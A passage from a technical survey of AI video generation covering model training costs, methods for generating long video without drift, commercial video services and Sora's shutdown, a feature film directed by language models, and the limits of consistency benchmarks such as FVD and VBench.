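|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Gen | 30 billion | About 100 million clips | Up to 6,144 H100s at once |
| HunyuanVideo | 13 billion | No total given | No total given |
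| Wan | 14 billion | Billions of images and videos combined | No total given |
| Seaweed-7B | 7 billion | About 100 million clips | 665,000 H100 hours |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 11 billion | 70 million clips | About 100,000 H200 hours |

HPC-AI Tech puts the cost of Open-Sora 2.0 at $199,600, assuming an H200 processor rents for $2 an hour. The team saved money by doing most of the training at 256 pixels, because training on a 129-frame clip at 768 pixels takes 40 times as long. In a blind test with 100 prompts and ten evaluators, Open-Sora 2.0 beat each rival, including HunyuanVideo and Gen-3, on at least two of three criteria. With so few prompts, a lead of several points could be due to chance. On VBench, Open-Sora 2.0 scored 0.7 points below Sora.

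The $199,600 covers "a single full training run". It excludes earlier experiments, salaries, data preparation and the cost to other companies of developing two components that the model reused. The network started from Flux, an 11-billion-parameter image model with open weights, and the autoencoder came from HunyuanVideo. By default, Flux also generates the first frame of every video, so part of the visual quality that evaluators saw came from Flux.

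ByteDance trained Seaweed-7B from scratch in 665,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $1.3 million at the same $2 an hour. That total doesn't include other versions of similar size that ByteDance trained with similar resources and used to choose the design. In a comparison of videos made from pictures, with more than 500 raters, Seaweed-7B had an Elo rating of 1,047, behind Kling 1.6 at 1,065 but ahead of Wan at 1,015 and HunyuanVideo at 944.

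## Generating long video piece by piece

HunyuanVideo and Wan denoise all the frames of a clip together, which is practical for five seconds of video but not for several minutes. Most research systems for longer video therefore generate it in pieces, continuing each piece from the one before. This removes the fixed limit on length, but errors in one piece carry over into the next.

### Why a whole long video costs too much

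A two-minute video is 24 times as long as a five-second one, so full spacetime attention needs 24², or 576, times as many comparisons. Generating the video as 24 separate five-second pieces needs only 24 times as many, plus whatever computation it takes to connect them. *Vorch-Director* (2026) claims that a single pass with full attention cannot reach a minute. This is a practical limit that depends on the hardware and on how much the autoencoder compresses the video.

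Long training videos are also scarce. *Diff-VF* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this scarcity and the computation required limit most models to clips of ten seconds or less. When a model generates video longer than its training clips, the footage tends to flicker and look overly smooth.

Viewers also have to wait for the whole clip, because all the frames are finished at the same time. In *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a whole-clip model took 219 seconds to make ten seconds of small (640×352) video. Interactive video can't be made this way, because later frames depend on actions the user hasn't taken yet.

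### How drift builds up

An autoregressive video model generates a short piece, usually called a chunk, and uses it as context for the next. In training, that context normally comes from real videos, but during generation it comes from the model's own output, which contains small errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Each chunk repeats some earlier errors and adds new ones, which causes drift. *LongForcing* (2026) shows typical symptoms: colours become too intense, and fine-grained artifacts appear late in the video.

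A simple calculation shows why small failure rates matter. Suppose that each five-second extension keeps a character intact 98% of the time. The chance that the character survives 24 extensions, or two minutes, is

$$0.98^{24}\approx 0.62$$

If each extension worked 90% of the time, only 8% of two-minute videos would succeed. Raising that to 95% would require each extension to work about 99.8% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and assume that every extension has the same chance of success. With drift, later extensions start from worse frames, so their chances are probably lower.

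Early errors also have more time to do damage. *TriTD* (2026) derives an upper bound on the total error of a video made of $C$ chunks, in which an error introduced at chunk $c$ has the weight

$$w_c=\frac{1-L^{\,C-c+1}}{1-L}$$

Here $L$ limits how strongly an error in the context can affect the next chunk. With $L=0.9$ and 24 chunks, an error in the first chunk has a weight of 9.2, compared with 1 for an error in the last. The bound assumes an idealised model of error, but it suggests that the first few seconds need particular care.

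Missing context can make a video inconsistent even without accumulated errors. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a girl who has her back to the camera at the end of a clip. If the model receives only those last frames, it has to invent her face when she turns round, even if the frames are flawless. Phenaki's extensions had the same problem in 2022.

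### Diffusion Forcing: a noise level for every frame

Ordinary video diffusion models give all frames of a clip the same noise level. In July 2024, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, gave each frame its own. For every training clip, they drew a separate noise level $t_i$ for each frame $i$, anywhere from no noise to pure noise, and trained the network to estimate the noise in all the frames:

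$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \lVert \epsilon^i-\epsilon_\theta(z^{i-1},x^i_{t_i},t_i)\rVert^2$$

In this loss, $x^i_{t_i}$ is the noisy frame, $\epsilon^i$ is its noise, and $z^{i-1}$ is the network's running summary of the frames before it. Noise acts as a partial mask that hides more of a frame as it increases, until pure noise hides the frame completely. The network learns to restore frames under any combination of noise levels, including the one needed to continue a video, where the past frames are clean and the next is noisy.

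To reduce drift, the program labels finished frames as slightly noisy during generation. The network has learned to treat noisy frames as uncertain, so small errors in them should have less influence.

Chen and colleagues tested this on footage from Minecraft and from DMLab, a set of simulated mazes. Their model generated about 1,000 frames without breaking down, far beyond its training length. The same network soon broke down when it was trained on clean past frames or with a single noise level for the whole clip. The evidence consists of sample videos from two narrow settings, and the network was small.

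SkyReels-V2, released in 2025, applies Diffusion Forcing to general text-to-video generation. In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of its 1.3-billion-parameter version on an H100 processor. It took 112 seconds to deliver its first frames at 960×540 and averaged about half a frame per second. It scored 82.67 on the VBench benchmark, slightly below the 84.26 of the similarly sized Wan model.

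### CausVid: a fast model that learns from a slow one

In December 2024, Yin, Zhang and colleagues described CausVid, which reduces the waiting time through distillation, where a fast model (the student) learns to reproduce the results of a slow one (the teacher). The teacher was a whole-clip diffusion transformer that made ten-second videos in 50 denoising steps. The student had the same architecture but needed only four steps, and its frames could attend only to their own chunk and earlier ones.

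Training had two stages. First, the teacher generated 1,000 examples, and the student learned to get from the same noise to the same videos. The main stage then used distribution matching, which compares the student's clips with real video in general instead of with particular examples. The student turned noisy versions of real videos into clean clips, and the program added fresh noise to the results. Two networks then estimated how to make each noisy clip more probable. One was the teacher, which had learned from real videos, and the other learned continuously from the student's clips. If $x$ is the student's clip and $\phi$ its parameters, training changes $\phi$ in the direction

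$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{student}})\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\phi}\right]$$

where each $s$ is one network's estimate. When the estimates agree, the student's clips resemble real ones as far as the networks can tell, and the update is zero. The whole process took about two days on 64 H100s.

The student also stores the attention keys and values of earlier frames in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new chunk. CausVid delivered its first frames after 1.3 seconds, compared with 219 seconds for the teacher, and then produced 9.4 frames per second. That was still slightly too slow to play its 12-frame-per-second videos in real time.

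On ten-second videos, CausVid scored 94.7 for temporal quality and 64.4 for frame quality, compared with 94.6 and 62.7 for its teacher. However, its videos flickered more than the teacher's and were less varied. On 30-second videos, it scored 94.9 and 63.4, ahead of five other methods for long video. Yin and colleagues show a 14-minute example with slight overexposure and say that quality declines in extremely long videos.

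The choice of teacher affected drift. A teacher that also generated video in chunks accumulated errors, and the student learned to reproduce them. A teacher that generated the whole clip at once didn't extend its own output, so it didn't accumulate these errors.

### Self Forcing: practice on the model's own output

During training, CausVid's student model used real video with added noise as the context for each chunk, but during generation it used its own finished chunks. In June 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues removed this difference with Self Forcing, in which the model generates an entire five-second video during training, chunk by chunk, using its own output as context. Distribution matching then compares the complete video with real video, so an error that spreads from the first chunk to the last affects the training signal.

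Running the full process during training would normally take too much memory, so the team used only four denoising steps per chunk and calculated the parameter updates through one of them, chosen at random each time. Training started from the small Wan model and took about 1.5 hours on 64 H100s.

Self Forcing generated 832×480 video at 17 frames per second, just above the video's playback rate of 16, with a delay of 0.69 seconds. The original Wan model took 103 seconds to produce its first frame. Huang and colleagues also report real-time generation on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On VBench, Self Forcing scored 84.31, about the same as the original Wan model, while a Wan-based version of CausVid scored 81.20.

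Huang and colleagues ran a further test that gives better evidence about drift. They compared training methods on the same model, first with chunks of three compressed frames and then with single frames. A five-second video has 21 compressed frames, so switching to single frames increases the number of pieces from 7 to 21 and gives errors more chances to spread.

| Training method | VBench score with 7 pieces | VBench score with 21 pieces |
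|---|---|---|
| Clean real frames as context | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| CausVid's method | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Only Self Forcing kept its quality, but not beyond the five seconds used in training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines in much longer videos.

### Memory of earlier frames

To keep generating indefinitely, Self Forcing stores only the most recent frames in a cache and deletes the oldest as new ones arrive. It generated ten-second videos at 16.1 frames per second this way, compared with 4.6 when it had to recompute the cache. But the cache no longer holds anything that has been out of view for long enough.

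One remedy is to store the first frames permanently. LongLive, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2025, does this and limits its attention to the first chunk, the two latest chunks and the current one, together about three seconds of video. It can generate 832×480 videos of a minute or more in real time, and other research groups have built on its weights. Judged by length alone, an open model therefore reached the third threshold (about a minute) in 2025, though below high definition.

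*Reference Forcing* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that compress old frames, retrieve relevant ones, maintain a changing set of memory tokens, or index memories by camera position. Indexing by camera position suits shots in which the camera returns to a place it has already shown.

Chang and colleagues' system stores up to five earlier clips and chooses those whose prompts are most similar to the current one. If several are equally similar, it picks the earliest, which has probably drifted least. Without this memory, the system's subject-consistency score fell from 0.946 to 0.781.

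A model that keeps earlier frames in memory may also copy their errors into later frames. The first frames are the safest reference, but relying on them too heavily can freeze the video.

### Genie 3 and interactive worlds

An interactive world model generates video while a user moves through the scene. It has to respond quickly and remember places the user has turned away from.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. According to the company, it generates 1280×720 video at 24 frames per second in real time and stays consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. Because a session can last longer than this memory, a place the user left several minutes ago may look different on return. At launch, only a small group of researchers and creators could use the model.

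### Correcting errors in 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce drift without training a large model from scratch. Chang and colleagues studied which denoising steps cause the drift. The final clip is a weighted average of the network's estimates of the clean clip at each step. The estimates from the middle steps looked stable, while those from the last steps, which add fine detail, contained most of the visible errors. Their system therefore averages only the middle estimates.

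They tested this together with their memory method on three-minute videos. Without either method, the image-quality score fell from 0.609 in the first 30 seconds to 0.308 in the last 30. With both, it fell only from 0.667 to 0.614. The videos made with both methods also had more motion than the baseline videos, so their consistency didn't come from keeping things still. The full system was also compared with seven others, including Self Forcing and SkyReels-V2, and scored highest for both subject consistency and amount of motion. Chang and colleagues also show a 30-second Kling video that becomes too sharp and saturated, but one chosen example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

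In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that drift is largely predictable. They gave a model the same noisy chunk twice, once with clean earlier frames as context and once with drifted ones, and compared its estimates. About 95% of the difference stayed the same when they repeated the test with other random noise. An add-on with 5.9 million parameters could therefore learn to correct most of the difference. Preparing the examples and training the add-on took about a day on one processor.

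Drift in these tests is the image quality of the first fifth of a 50-second video minus that of the whole video. With training on generated clips alone, the correction reduced drift from 11.3 points to 1.65, and adding 40 real clips brought it to −0.16. The best earlier published result was 3.57, but it came from a different base model and different prompts. Three methods that adjust generation without training did not reduce drift at this length. The measure covers only image quality, so a frozen video could score close to zero.

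### Whether the videos still move

*Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 30-second videos from 128 prompts, and those with the least drift also seemed to produce the least motion. Between the first and last five seconds, image quality changed by only 0.60 points for LongLive and 0.56 for Rolling Forcing, another model trained for long video. But these two models had the lowest scores for temporal quality, which combines consistency, smoothness and motion. Wang, Chen and colleagues infer that the two models avoided errors by producing nearly static videos.

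The team's own model uses intermediate versions of each earlier chunk as well as the finished one. Early denoising steps, which set the layout, use a rough version, while later steps use a more detailed one. Its image quality changed by 1.38 points, compared with 2.21 for Self Forcing and 4.36 for Causal Forcing, a related method. It also had the highest temporal quality of the seven models, so it reduced drift relative to Self Forcing without any sign of losing motion.

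Zhao and colleagues examined the trade-off more directly. Reference Forcing adds a separate attention path from each new frame to the first chunk, so the first chunk doesn't compete with recent frames, which carry the motion. A learned gate closes this path for things that weren't in the first chunk. The method also corrects the appearance stored for the older of the two recent chunks, but not the newer one, because changing that caused flicker.

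They compared it with LongLive and four other memory methods applied to LongLive. These are the scores for two-minute videos, where higher means more consistent or more motion:

| Method | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Forcing | 97.27 | 96.56 | 44.69 |
| LongLive-RAG | 97.09 | 96.25 | 49.92 |
| LongLive alone | 97.06 | 96.30 | 46.45 |
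| Deep Forcing | 96.93 | 96.18 | 50.94 |
| MemRoPE | 96.92 | 96.34 | 48.12 |
| Infinity-RoPE | 96.72 | 96.20 | 52.73 |

Reference Forcing's videos were the most consistent and had the least motion, while Infinity-RoPE's had the lowest subject consistency and the most motion. The differences in consistency are small, though, and this motion score can count a gradual change in someone's appearance as movement. *SNF-Bench* (2026) also points out that whole-frame scores can't separate the movement of things that should move from the movement of things that should stay still.

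Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured motion by tracking points through the video. One-minute videos from Reference Forcing had about as much motion by this measure as those from LongLive, but several simpler versions of the method had less. Sending the same information through the ordinary attention gave the highest consistency but reduced motion by 36%. Training without region masks, which limit each part of a new frame to the matching part of the first chunk, reduced it by 37%. When the team strengthened the new path too much, the scene almost froze.

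The trade-off between consistency and motion can be avoided. Applying Reference Forcing to Self Forcing made 30-second videos more consistent and raised the motion score from 40.9 to 65.1. In a study with seven participants, people preferred Reference Forcing to LongLive in 76% of comparisons for consistency and 72% for motion.

Diff-VF lets existing models generate videos four times their usual length without further training. It denoises overlapping windows of the video and groups widely spaced frames into temporary clips, so that distant parts of the video can influence each other. The windows start from partly shared noise, and increasing the shared portion makes the video more consistent but less varied. Yang and colleagues report that Diff-VF balances consistency and variety better than three earlier training-free methods.

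Zhao and colleagues also show two-hour videos generated in one run, in which the subject and background stay close to the first frame. These are selected examples of continuous scenes and are far from being films. The method uses only the first chunk as its reference, so it can't keep a character who enters later looking the same.

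## Commercial systems of 2025 and 2026, and films made with them

By 2025, research models could generate video for minutes at a time, though at low resolution. Commercial services produced better pictures but much shorter clips. In December 2024, the first public version of OpenAI's Sora could generate silent clips of up to 20 seconds on its most expensive plan. Several later services had shorter limits, but they added sound and cuts between shots, so one request could produce a short scene.

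### Clip length, sound and price

Google's Veo 3, which came out in May 2025, generated eight-second videos with speech and sound effects. Sora 2 followed on 30 September. Its app made 10-second clips with synchronised sound, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025). Users could also record a short video of themselves and place their likeness and voice in any scene. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the service as free at first, with limits that depended on available computing power.

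In early 2026, Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 could both generate videos of up to 15 seconds, with sound and several shots. On 31 July, Seedance 2.5 raised ByteDance's limit to 30 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路*, 2026).

Google's next line of video models, Gemini Omni, initially made clips of up to 10 seconds. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* lists the first version's resolution as 720p and its price as $0.10 per second, with sound. On 5 November 2026, Google released a version that makes clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan can use it in the Gemini app, and people without a subscription can try some of its features in Google's Flow and Vids (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

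Later that month, the Beijing start-up Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which makes clips of 4 to 30 seconds with sound. At 25 frames a second, the longest clips have 750 frames, compared with the 16 frames of the first video diffusion model in April 2022.

| System | Date | Longest single clip | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 app | September 2025 | 10 seconds | Free at launch, within limits |
| Gemini Omni Flash | By July 2026 | 10 seconds | $0.10 per second at 720p |
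| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds | About 5 yuan per second |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 seconds | $0.07 per second at 720p |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 30 seconds | 0.5 yuan per second at 1080p |

MAGI-2 costs about 7 US cents per second of video, or 15 yuan (roughly $2) for a full 30-second clip. The figure for Seedance 2.5 is an inference from 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026), which puts MAGI-2's price at a tenth of Seedance's. A low launch price doesn't necessarily mean a model is cheap to run, because a start-up may sell below cost to attract customers.

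### Generated resolution and delivered resolution

Companies often call their video "native", which can mean several things. In Google's announcement, native 15-second video means that the model generates the whole clip at once instead of extending a shorter one. The term does not refer to resolution. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*, the price of $0.07 per second is for 720p, and Google suggests making drafts at 360p or 720p, correcting them, and only then upgrading the finished clip to 1080p or 4K. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so most of the fine detail in an upgraded clip comes from the enlargement.

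*MAGI-2* (2026), Sand.ai's announcement, advertises 30 seconds of 1080p video, but it also lists 1080p upscaling among the parts of the system. Sand.ai had released a smaller version, *MAGI-2 Preview*, in August. According to its model card, the main network generates a clip at 512×896 pixels, and a second network, the refiner, raises the resolution to 1088×1920, more than four times as many pixels.

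Make-A-Video, Imagen Video and Movie Gen also saved computation by enlarging smaller clips. Here too, the enlarging network can't restore a face that has already changed in the small clip.

### Carrying a character across cuts and clips

A character can disappear from view at a cut within a clip, or at the join between two clips. Within a clip, the model generates all the shots together. MAGI-2, for example, processes text, video and sound as one sequence of tokens, so it can use a wide shot when generating the close-up that follows, even though the two pictures have little in common.

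When a model generates a new clip, its only information about earlier clips is what the user or the software supplies. Google's earlier models extended a video using only its last second. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes a version that uses up to 10 seconds of earlier footage. This should help when a character leaves the scene briefly, but a character who left 15 seconds ago still won't appear in the footage the model receives.

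Reference pictures help keep a character's appearance consistent over longer gaps. Omni 1.2 accepts pictures of characters, products or styles, along with sound and video clips of up to three seconds. MAGI-2 accepts up to 10 pictures, five videos and five sound recordings in one request. One of Sand.ai's sample videos uses references to keep a character's face and clothes the same in three flower gardens, through close-ups, wide shots and moments when leaves block the view. When Shy Kids made *Air Head* with Sora in 2024, the company relied on written descriptions, which specify clothing far less exactly than pictures do.

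Google also says that Omni 1.2 is more consistent than its predecessor. Such claims are hard to assess without scores or randomly selected clips, and Sand.ai's flower garden clips come from a showcase.

### How MAGI-2 uses 480 billion parameters

MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, 16 times as many as Meta's Movie Gen, but uses only about 28 billion of them for any one token. This is possible because it is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same small network after each attention layer. A mixture of experts has many such networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output is

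$$y=\sum_{i\in K(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $K(x)$ is the set of experts that the router chooses, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters without increasing the computation per token, as long as the router chooses the same number each time. MAGI-2 uses about 5.8% of its parameters at a time.

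Language models had already used this design. It suits video because clips contain many tokens, and in a conventional model every additional parameter adds computation for each token.

Moving data between processors is the main difficulty. A model this large needs many processors, each holding some of the experts, so a token has to travel to the processors that hold its chosen experts. With $N$ tokens, $k$ experts per token and $H_{\text{model}}$ numbers per token, the processors may have to exchange up to

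$$N\,k\,H_{\text{model}}$$

numbers. The traffic is also uneven. If many tokens choose experts on the same processor, the others have to wait for it.

Sand.ai's version, called Multi-Head Latent MoE, first compresses each token to a shorter list of $H_{\text{latent}}$ numbers and divides that list into pieces. Each piece has its own router and its own set of experts. All first pieces always go to one place, all second pieces to another, and so on, and the routers choose experts only after the pieces arrive. The exchange is then

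$$N\,H_{\text{latent}}$$

numbers, however many experts the routers choose. Because the traffic is known in advance, no processor receives an unexpected pile of tokens.

Sand.ai says it chose this design more to make a large model practical to train than to improve the model's output. *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports that in a test with 480 billion parameters and equal computation, training ran about 22% faster than with a related design that doesn't divide the tokens.

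The design doesn't reduce the computation needed for attention, so with full attention a 30-second clip still needs about nine times as many comparisons as a 10-second clip at the same resolution. It also doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the model. The August preview has 114 billion parameters, of which it uses about 6 billion per token, and its main network takes up 228 gigabytes. Anyone can download it, but running it requires eight data-centre processors, and it makes only 10-second clips. In the same format, 480 billion parameters would take up about 960 gigabytes.

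People in blind comparisons preferred MAGI-2 to the preview, but that doesn't show what the additional experts contributed, because Sand.ai also used about three times as much training data and added further training and a new upscaling stage. *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (罗, 2026) reports that the company promised at MAGI-2's launch to release the weights soon.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, less than six months after it launched the app. In a short farewell on social media, quoted in OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), the company told users, "What you made with Sora mattered". OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and website, and 24 September as the end of the API, which let developers use the model in their own software.

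An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), that the research team would keep working on simulating the world to help improve robots. Axios pointed to the computing power Sora used at a time when every leading AI company was short of it. Months later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of a wider cut to "server-intensive" side projects, and noted that Google and xAI were still developing video models.

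The Wall Street Journal gave a more detailed explanation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, while its users fell from about one million to 500,000. OpenAI also faced copyright problems, and some staff worried that a stream of low-quality videos would hurt the company's reputation. Competition from Anthropic then led OpenAI to move computing power to coding tools, business products and AI agents. It also cancelled training runs for new video models.

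The investment research company Sacra gives a much higher estimate in *Why Sora failed* of $15 million a day, or about $1.30 and 40 minutes of processor time for each 10-second clip. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day. Sacra puts monthly users at about five million, so each would have had to make more than two clips every day. The Journal's $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, or 1.5 a day for each of 500,000 users, which seems more plausible. The two estimates may also describe different months, since use of Sora fell sharply over the winter.

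Either way, Sora was hard to run profitably. Sacra's estimate of the cost per clip works out to 13 cents per second of video, nearly twice what Google charged for Omni 1.2 that November, and OpenAI had launched the app for free. Most of these accounts emphasise Sora's cost and what else OpenAI could do with the processors. The accounts mention the quality of the videos only when describing the staff's worries about the company's reputation.

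Sora may come back as a tool for professionals. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by veteran Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, former Sora research lead Bill Peebles and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would adapt Sora and sell software or services to film-makers, and OpenAI would receive a stake in it, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The two sides had not decided whether the start-up would get the model's weights. OpenAI had ended a planned partnership with Disney worth about $1 billion, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026).

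### A feature film directed by language models

In July 2026, the owner of a small YouTube channel tried to have language models make a feature film based on *The House on the Borderland*, an out-of-copyright horror novel by William Hope Hodgson. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model, wrote the storyboard and the code, gave instructions to the other models and checked their work. An image model made reference pictures and keyframes. Two versions of Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni Flash generated video from these images and written prompts, while other models supplied the narration and music or reviewed the results. The project used twelve models from five companies.

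The finished film runs for 6,454 seconds, or one hour and 48 minutes. Most of the footage didn't make it into the film:

| Footage | Clips | Seconds | Cost at $0.10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the film | 849 | 6,454 | $645.40 |
| Discarded | 5,509 | 45,007 | $4,500.70 |
| Total | 6,358 | 51,461 | $5,146.10 |

The costs are estimates based on Omni Flash's price at the time, although Veo made much of the film. They exclude the film-maker's time and subscriptions to language models at $200 a month. At the price of Omni 1.2 in November, the same footage would have cost about $3,600.

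The YouTube film-maker generated about eight seconds of video for every second used. Shy Kids had estimated a ratio of 300 to 1 for *Air Head* in 2024. Video models improved a great deal between the two projects, but the ratios also differ because the film-makers had different standards. Shy Kids repaired errors by hand to make a polished short film, while the YouTube film-maker kept many shots with obvious faults and considers the result a failure by the standards of cinema.

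Some faults came from the video models. The novel's half-human, half-swine monsters kept coming out as ordinary pigs. Veo got left and right wrong, gave lines to the wrong character, left out parts of the action and added cuts nobody had requested. Faces were a constant problem. In one scene, a character drinks from a bottle, drops it and then eats a glass that has turned into a cookie.

Shots that failed once were much more likely to fail again, which suggests that some requests were beyond the model. Repeating a shot therefore helped less than it would have if every attempt had the same chance of success.

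Other faults arose in planning. The film-maker had asked for a feature-length film, but Fable's first storyboard was only 49 minutes long, and a second language model that reviewed it did not flag the length. Fable also put too many actions and too much dialogue into eight-second shots, or wrote only 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage. After each viewing, the film-maker wrote about 400 lines of corrections. The language models dealt with the most common kinds of error and then stopped, so some mistakes survived several rounds of correction.

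Veo's faults and Fable's made each other worse. Veo did badly when a prompt contained too much or too little action for the length of the shot, and Fable was poor at judging that length. When a clip came back wrong, Fable often couldn't determine whether to rewrite the prompt or run it again. It also had difficulty detecting faults in the picture and sound.

One viewer found most scenes physically plausible but saw almost no continuity between shots. The clips used average 7.6 seconds, so the film has nearly 850 cuts where a room, a coat or a face can change. Reference pictures can keep a character's appearance steady, but a person or a program also has to keep track of details such as whether a door was open or which way the characters were facing. In this film, characters admire a waterfall while facing away from it.

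The film doesn't meet the sixth threshold, a feature film made from one prompt. Language models did most of the work and could supervise hours of video generation without help, but a person watched each version and told them what to fix.

### Films with people in charge

Human-led features such as *Hell Grind* don't cross it either, however good they look, because people decide what the film needs and which clips to keep. They are mainly evidence of what video models can contribute to a film.

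Another YouTube creator makes 20-minute anime episodes by generating clips with Seedance 2 and editing them together by hand. A viewer who compared them with the Hodgson film thought the episodes were much better, close to a low-budget anime production, despite some unnatural movements and failed scenes. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from human direction, because the creator also used a different, more expensive video model and each episode is less than a fifth as long as the film.

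## What tests show about consistency

AI video is visibly more consistent in 2026 than it was in 2022. The improvement is harder to measure, because the standard scores also depend on other things and few early and recent models have been evaluated on the same test.

### How little FVD responds to flicker

Most papers from 2022 and 2023 report FVD, the distance between the statistics of real and generated clips. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* tested how much of this score reflects motion. The researchers made two damaged versions of real videos from six collections. In one, every frame of a video had the same warp or blur, so the picture stayed steady. In the other, each frame had a new warp or blur of the same strength, which made the video wobble. Single frames were equally bad in both versions, with FID scores that differed by at most about 1%.

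The wobble raised FVD by 14% to 18% in four of the collections, by 36% for time-lapse footage of skies and by only 4% for footage of faces. When the researchers warped the wobbling videos slightly less than the steady ones, the wobbling videos got the better (lower) score, 311 against 317, although the researchers expected most people to find the steady videos closer to the originals.

The researchers also tested videos with no motion. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several older models, replaced every clip with 16 copies of its first frame, and then picked 2,048 of these frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. For DIGAN, a GAN trained on the sky footage, FVD was 157 for ordinary moving clips and 116 for the selected frozen ones. But on clips of human actions, the same model had an FVD of 562 with motion and 716 without.

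The cause is the network that supplies FVD's features. It learned to recognise human actions, which often takes only one frame, since a saxophone in the picture is enough to identify "playing saxophone". The researchers replaced it with VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. With these features, random warping raised the distance about five times as much as before. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) supports this explanation by splitting the distance into parts. Differences in appearance account for more of the distance than flicker does when the usual features are used, but less when VideoMAE-v2's are.

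FVD can still provide evidence about consistency when the quality of single frames stays the same, as in the test of Video LDM's enlarging model. But in most comparisons between early models, both the frames and the motion improve, and FVD can't separate the two effects.

### Why a frozen picture gets a perfect score

Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, replaced the single number with 16 separate scores. One of them, subject consistency, measures whether a person, animal or object keeps its appearance. An image network called DINO turns each frame into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The product of the lists for frames $a$ and $b$, written $s(a,b)$, is 1 if they are identical and smaller if they differ. For a clip of $T$ frames, the score is

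$$S=\frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl(s(1,t)+s(t-1,t)\bigr)$$

One consistency test compares each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it. Comparing with the first frame catches slow changes, such as a coat that gradually turns from green to blue, while comparing with the previous frame catches sudden ones.

Suppose a three-frame clip shows a dog turning its head. Neighbouring frames have a similarity of 0.95, and the first and last have a similarity of 0.88. The score is

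$$\frac{(0.95+0.95)+(0.88+0.95)}{4}\approx 0.93$$

If the clip instead repeats its first frame three times, every similarity is 1, so the score is 1. The clip of the moving dog scores lower, even if it looks perfectly real.

VBench therefore also measures motion. Software estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames, averages the largest 5% of these movements and uses the result to classify the clip as static or moving. The "dynamic degree" is the percentage of a model's clips that move. Huang and colleagues tested four early models:

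| Model | Subject consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 92.2% | 42.2% |
| LaVie | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| ModelScope | 89.9% | 66.4% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The four models' ranking for consistency is exactly the reverse of their ranking for motion. This would happen by chance one time in 24, but the pattern fits the formula. Huang and colleagues also suspect that relatively static scenes helped some models score well. The dynamic degree only partly corrects for this, because a clip with a little motion can count the same as one with a lot.

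A model can score near 90% and still preserve identity poorly. ModelScope scored 89.9%, yet it produced the clip in which Will Smith's face morphs. That score isn't comparable with the higher one Alibaba reported for Wan, because Alibaba used its own benchmark.

### Consistency and change in VBench-2.0

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of VBench's measures were close to saturation by 2025. It introduces 18 harder measures, each with about 70 prompts. One checks whether a face stays the same by comparing facial features between frames. A detection program counts objects in every frame to check whether they vanish, merge or multiply. For many other measures, an AI model that can process video answers questions about the clip, such as whether food got smaller after a bite.

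Some prompts also require something to change. If a river is supposed to turn from blue to brown, the questions cover its colour at the start, its colour at the end and whether it changed. These are the scores most relevant to consistency, in percent:

| Measure | Sora | Kling 1.6 | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes stay the same | 98.2 | 91.8 | 83.0 | 87.2 |
| Face stays the same | 78.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 69.5 |
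| Number of objects stays the same | 74.6 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
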